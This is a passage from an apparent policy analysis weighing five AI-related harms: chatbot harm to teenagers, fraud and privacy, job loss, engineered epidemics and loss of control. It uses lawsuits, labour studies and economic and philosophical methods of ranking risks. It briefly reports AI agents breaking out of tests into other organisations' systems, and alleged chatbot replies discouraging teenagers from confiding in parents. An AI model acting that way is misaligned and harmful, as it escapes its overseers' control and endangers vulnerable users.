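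Governments then began suing OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida became the first state to sue the company in June 2026, that British Columbia followed in September, and that dozens of private suits were on file by October. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

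The eight state complaints against OpenAI are not independent of one another. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states coordinated, share the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may also all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. But Common Sense Media said in October that some of these protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

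Even a clear win for the states might not show whether chatbots cause suicides. They are suing under consumer protection laws, and courts usually decide such cases on whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly. A court could find that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing without deciding why any particular child died. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, is a loose precedent. It required the company to add safety measures to Facebook and Instagram while researchers still disagreed about how much harm those platforms do.

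### From documented cases to causation

The number of teenagers who used a chatbot before dying by suicide is weak evidence that chatbots contribute to suicide. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, then about 64% of those who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have told it their plans. Transcripts are better evidence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends. If a log shows this happening shortly before a death, coincidence is no longer the obvious explanation, although it remains unclear what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

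Experiments could help, but the existing ones mostly concern adults and milder outcomes. In a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), 981 adults were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A cleaner test would be to pay a random half of a group of teenage users to stop for a month, as economists have done with adults and Facebook.

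The strongest objection to the case against chatbots is that they may help more young people than they hurt. In a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for mental health advice, and 93% of them said it helped. Their own reports are weak evidence that it did. But many of them may have had no therapist to ask, and any suicides that chatbots prevent won't appear in lawsuits.

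Even small effects matter at this scale. If ChatGPT's replies tipped one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people towards or away from an attempt, that would be 120 people in a week. Court cases can't reveal an effect of this size. Researchers might detect it by linking chat logs to health records, but OpenAI holds the logs.

### Are consumers treated fairly?

Chatbots can mislead adults too. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Companies can also mislead consumers through advertising. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against DoNotPay for selling its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked like one. DoNotPay agreed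 to pay $193,000.

Criminals also use AI to deceive people. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers mock phishing emails and recorded who clicked the link. Generic spam got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient got 54%, and so did emails that an AI model had researched and written by itself. The time experts needed to tailor emails used to limit this kind of fraud, and the model makes most of that time unnecessary.

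National figures are less dramatic so far. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, or around 4% of all the losses reported to it. These figures could be much too low, because people deceived by a clone of their grandson's voice may never learn that AI was used. They could also overstate AI's role, since complaints about fake investments in AI companies also mention AI. Many scams need only a cheap model that anyone can download, and rules for frontier developers would not cover such models.

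Privacy harms are even harder to quantify. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and concluded that all six used people's conversations for training by default. Many users would probably not mind, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and those who never found the setting to opt out gave little real consent to this use.

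### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC has been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023, according to Claims Journal (2025). In September 2025 it also demanded information from seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The second inquiry is a market study, which normally ends in a report that can take years, although the agency may use what it learns to open or assist an enforcement case.

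The FTC's 2026 investigation began in the summer, after AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks later. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

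Two legal tests connect a hacking agent to consumer protection. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a company that advertises careful safety work may be liable if the work was careless. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The unfairness test involves the same kind of weighing that Lindblom's official would have to do, but for only one practice at a time.

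An FTC investigation does not establish that a company has caused harm, and politics may have influenced the choice of targets. The FTC's chair also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

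### What consumers gain

Consumers have mostly done well so far on price, quality and choice. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. ChatGPT also still has competition, since rivals hold just over half of the American market by the states' own account.

Algorithmic pricing could harm consumers. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers add the same groceries to their baskets on Instacart, a delivery service. About three quarters of the items were offered at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. Instacart said the prices were part of random tests and were not based on personal data, and it ended the tests within weeks. Like scams, this kind of pricing doesn't require a frontier model.

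Economists measure the gain to users as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $30. Most people use chatbots free of charge, so there is no price from which to infer their value. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson therefore asked Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for a sum of money, and varied the sum at random. If K(p) is the share of users who turn down an offer of p dollars and keep the service, the average value per user is the area under that curve:

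average value = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> K(p) dp

The average came to about $98 a month. Across some 82 million adult users, that is roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what the leading AI companies earned from American users that year. The *AI Index Report 2026* put the figure at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

There are good reasons to doubt that people are $172 billion better off. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A more serious problem is that each person answers on the assumption that everyone else will keep the product. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month if their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A student who uses a chatbot because the whole class does may also prefer that nobody used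 it. The method also counts dependence as a benefit, since the more dependent a teenager is on an AI companion, the more money they would ask for to go a month without it, and the larger the measured surplus.

Most restrictions would put only a little of this surplus at risk. Suppose a testing rule delayed a new model by three months, and 100 million people valued it at $5 a month more than the old one. The delay would cost them $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the yearly total. This estimate leaves out benefits people don't get directly from chatbots, such as faster drug research. Only a ban on existing products would put the whole $172 billion at risk.

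### Exposure is not job loss

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That summer, Goldman Sachs estimated that wide adoption would displace 6–7% of workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most displaced workers would find other work. The forecasts differ at least as much on how quickly people will find new jobs as on what AI can do.

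Many large figures about AI and work measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings many later studies use, count a task as exposed if a language model, on its own or with suitable software, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. By this standard, about 19% of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, but this is not a forecast that they will lose their jobs.

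Take a job in which 40% of the working time goes on exposed tasks, and suppose AI halves the time these take. The same output now needs 20% less labour. If wages are the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by 20%, and customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Employment then becomes

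0.8<sup>1−e</sup>

times its old level. With e at 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. With e at 1 it stays the same, and with e at 1.5 it *rises* by about 12%. The same exposure can destroy jobs in payroll processing, where nobody wants twice as many payslips, and create them in software.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most closely watched study of actual employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and run to June 2026 in the latest version. They find no widespread job loss. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

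Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but showed no similar pattern where they mostly use it to assist a worker.

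To help gauge how much of this is due to AI, the estimates below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
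| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, account for almost none of the gap. Education accounts for about half, perhaps because graduates' jobs have been doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the raw gap.

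Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations were diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not causal. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also appears where automation is common and workers are young, which the rival explanations do not naturally predict.

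### Studies that find little

Other studies find almost no effect on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2% on either. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and Brookings (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, and over 80% reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

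These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they appear to. Young people make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a steep fall among them barely changes an average. The Danish study mostly follows people who already have jobs, so it would not include graduates whom nobody hired. It also ends in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

One would expect AI to cut call centre jobs first, because customers rarely want more calls when calls get cheaper. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), reports that employment worldwide is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A 5.3% fall over more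 than two and a half years is a real loss, but it is slow for an occupation that many people expected to disappear.

### What the unemployment rate can and can't tell us

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei made his forecast. The forecast runs to 2030, so it hasn't failed, but reaching 10% would require about 10 million more unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million.

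The US job market was weaker in November than the 4% unemployment rate makes it look. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work or are waiting for recall from a layoff, so a graduate who gives up looking is not counted. Even if the whole decline were hidden unemployment, which is very unlikely given retirements and lower immigration, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Some economists Rainey quotes were alarmed by the jobs report, while another called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. AI investment is also creating work in manufacturing for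 now.

Even when unemployment is low, people who are shut out of jobs can be seriously harmed. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012) found that Canadians who graduated into a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. If AI is closing entry-level jobs, today's graduates could face similar losses, which would last longer if the jobs never came back.

Whether job losses become mass unemployment depends heavily on how fast they happen. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and most of them find other work. Ten million extra job losses spread over ten years would add about 83,000 a month, or 5%, which existing unemployment insurance could probably absorb. If they all happened in one year, they would add 833,000 a month, and those people would be competing with others already looking for work.

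## Can the five problems be ranked on one scale?

The evidence on the five problems comes in units that can't be added together. They include a yearly probability for an epidemic, a company's rating of "low" for misaligned models, and a gap in employment growth for workers. Lindblom's official has to convert these into something comparable or find a way of choosing that doesn't need a full comparison. Economists have the most developed method of conversion, which is to multiply each harm by its probability and put a price on the result.

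### Expected harm

Suppose a frontier model might help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If it is 0.01%, the expected toll is 1,000. A harm that reliably kills 10,000 people a year would rank below the epidemic in the first case and above it in the second. Better data on the reliable harm wouldn't settle the order, because it depends on the chance of the epidemic, which is the least certain number. Disagreement on this scale is realistic, since even the median estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight between superforecasters and AI specialists.

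To compare deaths with lost jobs, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, given in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

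The comparison can include two more invented harms. In the first, AI puts 10 million people out of work for a year, at a loss of $60,000 each. In the second, chatbots contribute to 500 teenage deaths a year and leave 3 million other teenagers worse off by the equivalent of $2,000 each.

| Harm in one year (illustration) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 1% chance | 100,000 × $14.2 million | $1,420 billion |
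| Job losses | 10 million × $60,000 | $600 billion |
| Harm to teenagers, if a minor's life counts double | 500 × $28.4 million + 3 million × $2,000 | $20.2 billion |
| Epidemic, 0.01% chance | 1,000 × $14.2 million | $14.2 billion |
| Harm to teenagers, if all lives count the same | 500 × $14.2 million + 3 million × $2,000 | $13.1 billion |

Consumer fraud is the easiest harm to place on a single scale, because victims already report it in dollars. The FBI recorded nearly $900 million in AI-related losses for 2025, which would rank last among the five problems.

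In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's in some of its calculations, using $26 million for minors. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because the evidence came from four surveys of what people said they would pay, none of them about product safety (Federal Register, 2026). The Commission also objected that the value of a life would have halved on a person's eighteenth birthday, and worried that it would seem to be inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted. It now uses one value for all ages but says it can still give children priority for other reasons. In the illustration, the choice of whether to count a child's life double is enough to determine whether teenagers rank above or below the unlikely epidemic.

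The other dollar values are no more reliable. The $60,000 covers lost pay but leaves out the misery of unemployment and what customers gain if AI makes services cheaper. It also gives a dollar lost by a bookkeeper the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder. The $2,000 has no basis, because no market exists where teenagers pay to avoid depending on a chatbot, and the surveys used to measure consumer surplus would count their dependence as a benefit.

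Loss of control poses another problem for the method, because the value of a statistical life applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying would not agree to die for $14.2 million. Applied to all 340 million Americans, the official value comes to about $4.8 quadrillion, which is roughly 150 years of national output and more than anyone could pay. The method also treats ten million deaths at once like ten million separate deaths, although an epidemic on that scale might cause hospitals and governments to collapse too.

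### Discounting

Some of these harms would come decades from now, so the official also needs a discount rate. A harm H that happens in t years counts today as

H / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

where r is the yearly rate. One million deaths in 50 years count as about 372,000 deaths today at 2%, 228,000 at 3% and 34,000 at 7%. All three rates have been in official use recently. As EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes, the Biden administration replaced rates of 3% and 7% with a uniform 2% in 2023. For effects in the far future, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes, the rate would gradually fall to 1.1%. The White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the version from 2003, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

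A change of president thus cut the weight given to a death in 2076 by more than a third at the lower restored discount rate, and by about nine tenths at the higher one. It barely changed the weight given to next year's unemployment, but greatly reduced the weight given to a permanent loss of control. It also somewhat reduced the weight given to harm to a fifteen-year-old whose troubles last into middle age.

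### How much to spend on extinction risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies these tools to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones starts by noting that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% gave up about 4% of GDP.

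What the risk is worth isn't yet what society should spend, because the money might not achieve much. Jones's model brings in its effectiveness. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = e × d × v

where s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, d is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for e, 1% for d and 180 for v, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

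His main calculation, which solves the full model, gives a much larger answer. He assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He discounts the future at 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the figure rises to 29.5%.

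Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In his main calculation, it also falls to zero, from 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% to nothing at 0.1%.

The least certain input is how much the spending reduces the risk. Economists have decades of data on what people pay to avoid small risks, but nobody has observed how a billion dollars of alignment research changes the chance of extinction, so Jones tries a range of values. His estimate therefore depends on which assumptions the reader accepts. By the standards agencies already use for road safety, someone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that spending is moderately effective should want far more of it than there is now, while someone who puts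 the risk at a tenth of that can accept the whole model and still favor spending nothing.

Attitudes to risk matter just as much. In slides from November, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the answer is 33%. With stronger risk aversion, it drops to 2% or less, because people then value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. But if AI also halved ordinary mortality by curing diseases, even quite risk-averse people should accept about 25%, because they would care about their total risk of death, whether from AI or disease.

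### Why threats can't be judged one at a time

Jones's calculation covers a single threat. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that assessing threats one at a time and funding every project that passes can lead to bad decisions, even when each calculation is right. An official who ran a calculation like Jones's for each of the five problems could go wrong in this way.

They describe each threat by two numbers. Willingness to pay, w, is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up permanently to be rid of the threat. (This w is unrelated to the official's weights.) The cost, t, is the share it would actually have to give up. On the usual test, society should avert any threat for which w is greater than t.

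The trouble is that large threats change how well off everyone is, and so how much a further gain or loss matters. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, someone whose consumption doubles gets only a quarter as much from an extra dollar as before. Martin and Pindyck convert w and t into changes in welfare, which at this coefficient are

B = w / (1 − w) and K = t / (1 − t)

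They prove that benefits measured like this add up, while costs multiply. The best set of threats to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of B) / (product of all the (1 + K))

Averting nothing scores 1. Suppose that society would pay up to 60% of its consumption to avert an engineered pandemic and could do so for 40%. Suppose also that it would pay up to 20% to avert mass unemployment and could do so for 15%.

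| Threats averted (illustration) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Mass unemployment only | 1.25 / 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Both | 2.75 / 1.96 | 1.40 |
| Pandemic only | 2.50 / 1.67 | 1.50 |

Considered on its own, averting mass unemployment is better than doing nothing. But society does best by averting the pandemic and putting up with the unemployment.

Removing one danger weakens the case for removing another because people can then expect to be better off, so a loss of income hurts less. People were willing to pay 20% to avert mass unemployment while a pandemic also threatened to make them poorer, but they would pay only about 9% once the pandemic was averted. The cost of averting the pandemic doesn't affect the 9% figure, because in the model that cost scales down everything else in proportion. A cheap way to avert a very serious threat therefore makes other measures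 harder to justify, just as much as an expensive one does.

This result also undermines the idea of starting at the top of a ranking and working down. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces one large threat and two smaller ones. It would pay half its consumption to avert the largest, which would cost a third of consumption, and three eighths to avert each smaller one, which would cost a fifth. If it could avert only one, it should choose the largest, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but the best choice is to avert only the two smaller threats, which scores 1.41. An official who dealt with the worst problem first would miss that option. Five problems give only 32 possible sets, so checking them all is easy once the costs and benefits have been estimated.

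Getting the numbers is harder. Martin and Pindyck analyzed seven real threats using figures they stress are rough. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, society should avert five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a coefficient of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, although averting any of those three would be worth its cost in isolation. With a coefficient of 1, each threat can be judged alone. This is also nearly right if the combined benefits are small, which may be true of a package on chatbot safety and deceptive advertising but can't be true of one that includes the survival of humanity.

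The model fits loss of control badly because it assumes that catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer, which is why each threat makes protection from the others more valuable. (In a follow-up, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) include deaths by using the value of a statistical life, and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.) Extinction would leave no survivors. If AI might kill everyone in 2040, there is less reason to invest now in a better labour market for 2050, so averting extinction makes other long-term investments more worthwhile. Jones's model works this way, since he would count other extinction risks as a reason to discount the future more heavily. Dealing with loss of control therefore strengthens the case for tackling the other four problems if it would otherwise kill everyone, and weakens that case if it would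 leave poorer survivors.

### When criteria disagree

Perhaps the official should compare the problems on several criteria instead of converting everything into money. A family choosing a house picks the one that does best on most of its criteria, without putting a price on the garden. Suppose the official uses three criteria and orders three of the problems as follows.

| Criterion (illustration) | First | Second | Third |
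|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Loss of control | Mass unemployment | Harm to children |
| Numbers soon affected | Mass unemployment | Harm to children | Loss of control |
| Ease of remedy | Harm to children | Loss of control | Mass unemployment |

Loss of control ranks above mass unemployment on two of the three criteria, severity and ease of remedy. Mass unemployment ranks above harm to children on severity and number of people affected. Harm to children ranks above loss of control on number of people affected and ease of remedy. Each problem ranks above one of the others on two criteria and below the other on two, so there is no top priority.

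Whoever sets the agenda would decide which problem ranks first. If a committee compares loss of control with unemployment and then compares the winner with harm to children, harm to children ranks first. If it starts with unemployment and harm to children, loss of control ranks first. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, because every problem gets three points.

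Changing a ranking in the table can remove the cycle. An official who thinks that sending cheques to the unemployed is easier than aligning a superhuman system would swap the last two places for ease of remedy, and unemployment would then beat both of the others. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet four modest conditions: it must produce a consistent order, respect unanimity, compare any two options only by how the criteria rank those two, and not let a single criterion decide everything.

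Rankings also leave out how large the differences are, which the official may well know. Losing control of AI for good is far more severe than a decade of job losses for clerks, but the two might differ only slightly in how easy they are to remedy. The cycle would disappear if the official could say how much severity makes up for how much difficulty, but that would require a weight, and the reason for using criteria was to avoid weights.

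### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers think the search for exact weights rests on a mistake about values. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang rejects the standard view that a scale of units can always measure how far apart two items are in value, and that one item must always be better than the other, worse or equally good. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that those three options might suit lengths and weights but don't suit values. She adds a fourth, called parity.

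A standard argument holds that two options can stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one programme would protect 200 children from serious harm and another would save 50,000 bookkeepers' jobs, and that after careful thought neither seems better. If they were equally good, saving one more job would make the second programme better. Hardly anyone thinks that 50,001 jobs would do that. So the programmes aren't equally good, and if neither is better, they must stand in some other relation.

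People can still compare the problems when some options are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) defend Chang's view that very different things can be compared, and nobody would hesitate to choose protecting 200,000 children over saving 50 jobs. But parity rules out a complete ranking because, as Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, it isn't transitive. The programme for children is on a par with saving 50,000 jobs and also with saving 50,001, yet saving 50,001 jobs is better than saving 50,000. An official therefore can't build a full ranking of the five problems by comparing them two at a time.

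The example can also be explained in other ways. There may be an exact rate of exchange between children's safety and jobs that nobody knows, or "better" may just be a vague word, like "bald". This makes little difference to the official, because on any of these explanations a wide range of weights is defensible and economics can't settle which to use.

The most practical reply to Chang is that governments set weights whether they believe in them or not. If a government can spend $100 million on either preventing ten children's deaths or saving 5,000 jobs, and it chooses the children, it has acted as if one child's life were worth at least 500 jobs. It has used that weight even if it never writes it down, and writing it down can expose waste. If one agency turns down measures that would save a life for $5 million while another pays $50 million per life, moving money from the second to the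 first would save more people for the same total spending.

That is a good argument for looking at the weights that budgets imply, but it doesn't prove that anyone ought to follow them. A single choice reveals only a limit ("at least 500 jobs"), and next year's budget may imply a different limit because there is a new minister. The argument doesn't refute parity either. On Chang's view, when a government chooses between programmes that are on a par, it commits itself to one of them, and that commitment helps to give it a reason it didn't have before. The implied weight would then be a result of the decision and couldn't have guided it.

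### Guarding against the worst case

The same dispute arises over probabilities. Economists often say that people's choices reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, agrees, but observes that one could also work out probabilities for cars and strangers from the choices of his two Labradors, and it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. He thinks regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty, in which they can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. He gives horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years as a possible example.

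One rule for such cases is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, and no weights beyond a judgement about which disaster is worst. In the illustration below, points represent how good or bad each result would be.

| Policy (illustration) | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | +100 | −1,000 |
| Tests before release | +90 | −400 |
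| Ban on more capable models | +10 | −50 |

Under maximin, a regulator would choose the ban even if the best case without new rules were worth a million points. John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only when the chooser cannot rely on probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Sunstein doubts that regulators can be so indifferent to gains. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits for health, safety and income. An earlier essay, *Maximin*, argues that the rule would generally reduce well-being if regulators adopted it, though it can be attractive in a few kinds of cases.

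Sunstein defends maximin against the popular objection that it makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. The objection applies only if the chooser can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which is impossible under Knightian uncertainty. But he thinks such uncertainty is rare, because officials can usually at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%.

The ban also has a worst case, which might be −600 if it drove development into a secret programme abroad. Maximin would then pick tests before release. Sunstein argued in 2002, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of the principle based on Rawls's conditions, would consider only realistic threats. But deciding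 which threats are realistic means judging their probability, and people who disagree about AI disagree about those probabilities.

Applied to the five problems, maximin comes close to being a ranking. Loss of control has the worst worst case, so maximin ranks any measure that would make that outcome even slightly less bad above any amount of help for children, consumers or workers. Sunstein suggests a softer version, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. This is sensible advice, but as he acknowledges, it works only if people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. People couldn't agree on that when comparing a lost childhood with mass unemployment.

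### Measures that suit many rankings

The official may not need a precise ranking to make good decisions. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall.

The same method works for the epidemic that might kill 10 million people. Suppose that compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk by a tenth. At $14.2 million per life, screening would be worth $142 billion a year if the yearly risk is 1%, and $1.42 billion if it is 0.01%. If screening costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having at either estimate. If it costs $5 billion, it is worth having only if the yearly risk is above about 0.035%. The official has to decide whether the risk exceeds that level, which is easier than estimating the risk exactly.

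Officials can treat disagreement about values in a similar way, by looking for measures that people with different rankings can all accept. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, from many perspectives, and then for the most neglected of these. His list includes independent testing of the latest models, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and plans for a slowdown in case governments later want one. He concentrates on catastrophic risks, but the approach could cover all five problems.

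Suppose three people score the measures below. The first gives priority to loss of control, the second to child safety, and the third to jobs. Each gives a positive score to any measure that would be an improvement by their own standards.

| Measure (illustration) | Loss of control first | Children first | Jobs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | +3 | +3 | +1 |
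| Ban on more capable models | +9 | +1 | −4 |
| Adults-only chatbots | 0 | +8 | −1 |
| Wage insurance | −1 | 0 | +8 |

Only tests and incident reporting score zero or higher with everyone. A legislature could pass both without settling which problem matters most. It would not have to compare one person's scores with another's, so Chang's doubts about common units are no obstacle.

However, such a rule favours modest measures. If loss of control is likely and only drastic action can prevent it, the measures that nobody objects to will be too weak. The results also depend on whose rankings count. Someone who believes that any new regulation hands power to China would veto every measure in the table, and if enough perspectives are included, someone will object to any measure. Todd writes that every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better". Leaving out the perspectives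 that seem unreasonable means judging between rankings again. It would help to know how people actually rank the problems, which is covered in "How do experts and the public rank them, and does attention to one cost the others?"

Screening measures one at a time can also miss a package that everyone would prefer. Tests and incident reporting together give the three people 8, 5 and 1 points. If the scores can simply be added, adopting all five measures gives them 16, 14 and 4. All three people are then better off, although each of the other three measures, considered alone, would have drawn an objection from at least one of them.

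## How do experts and the public rank them, and does attention to one cost the others?

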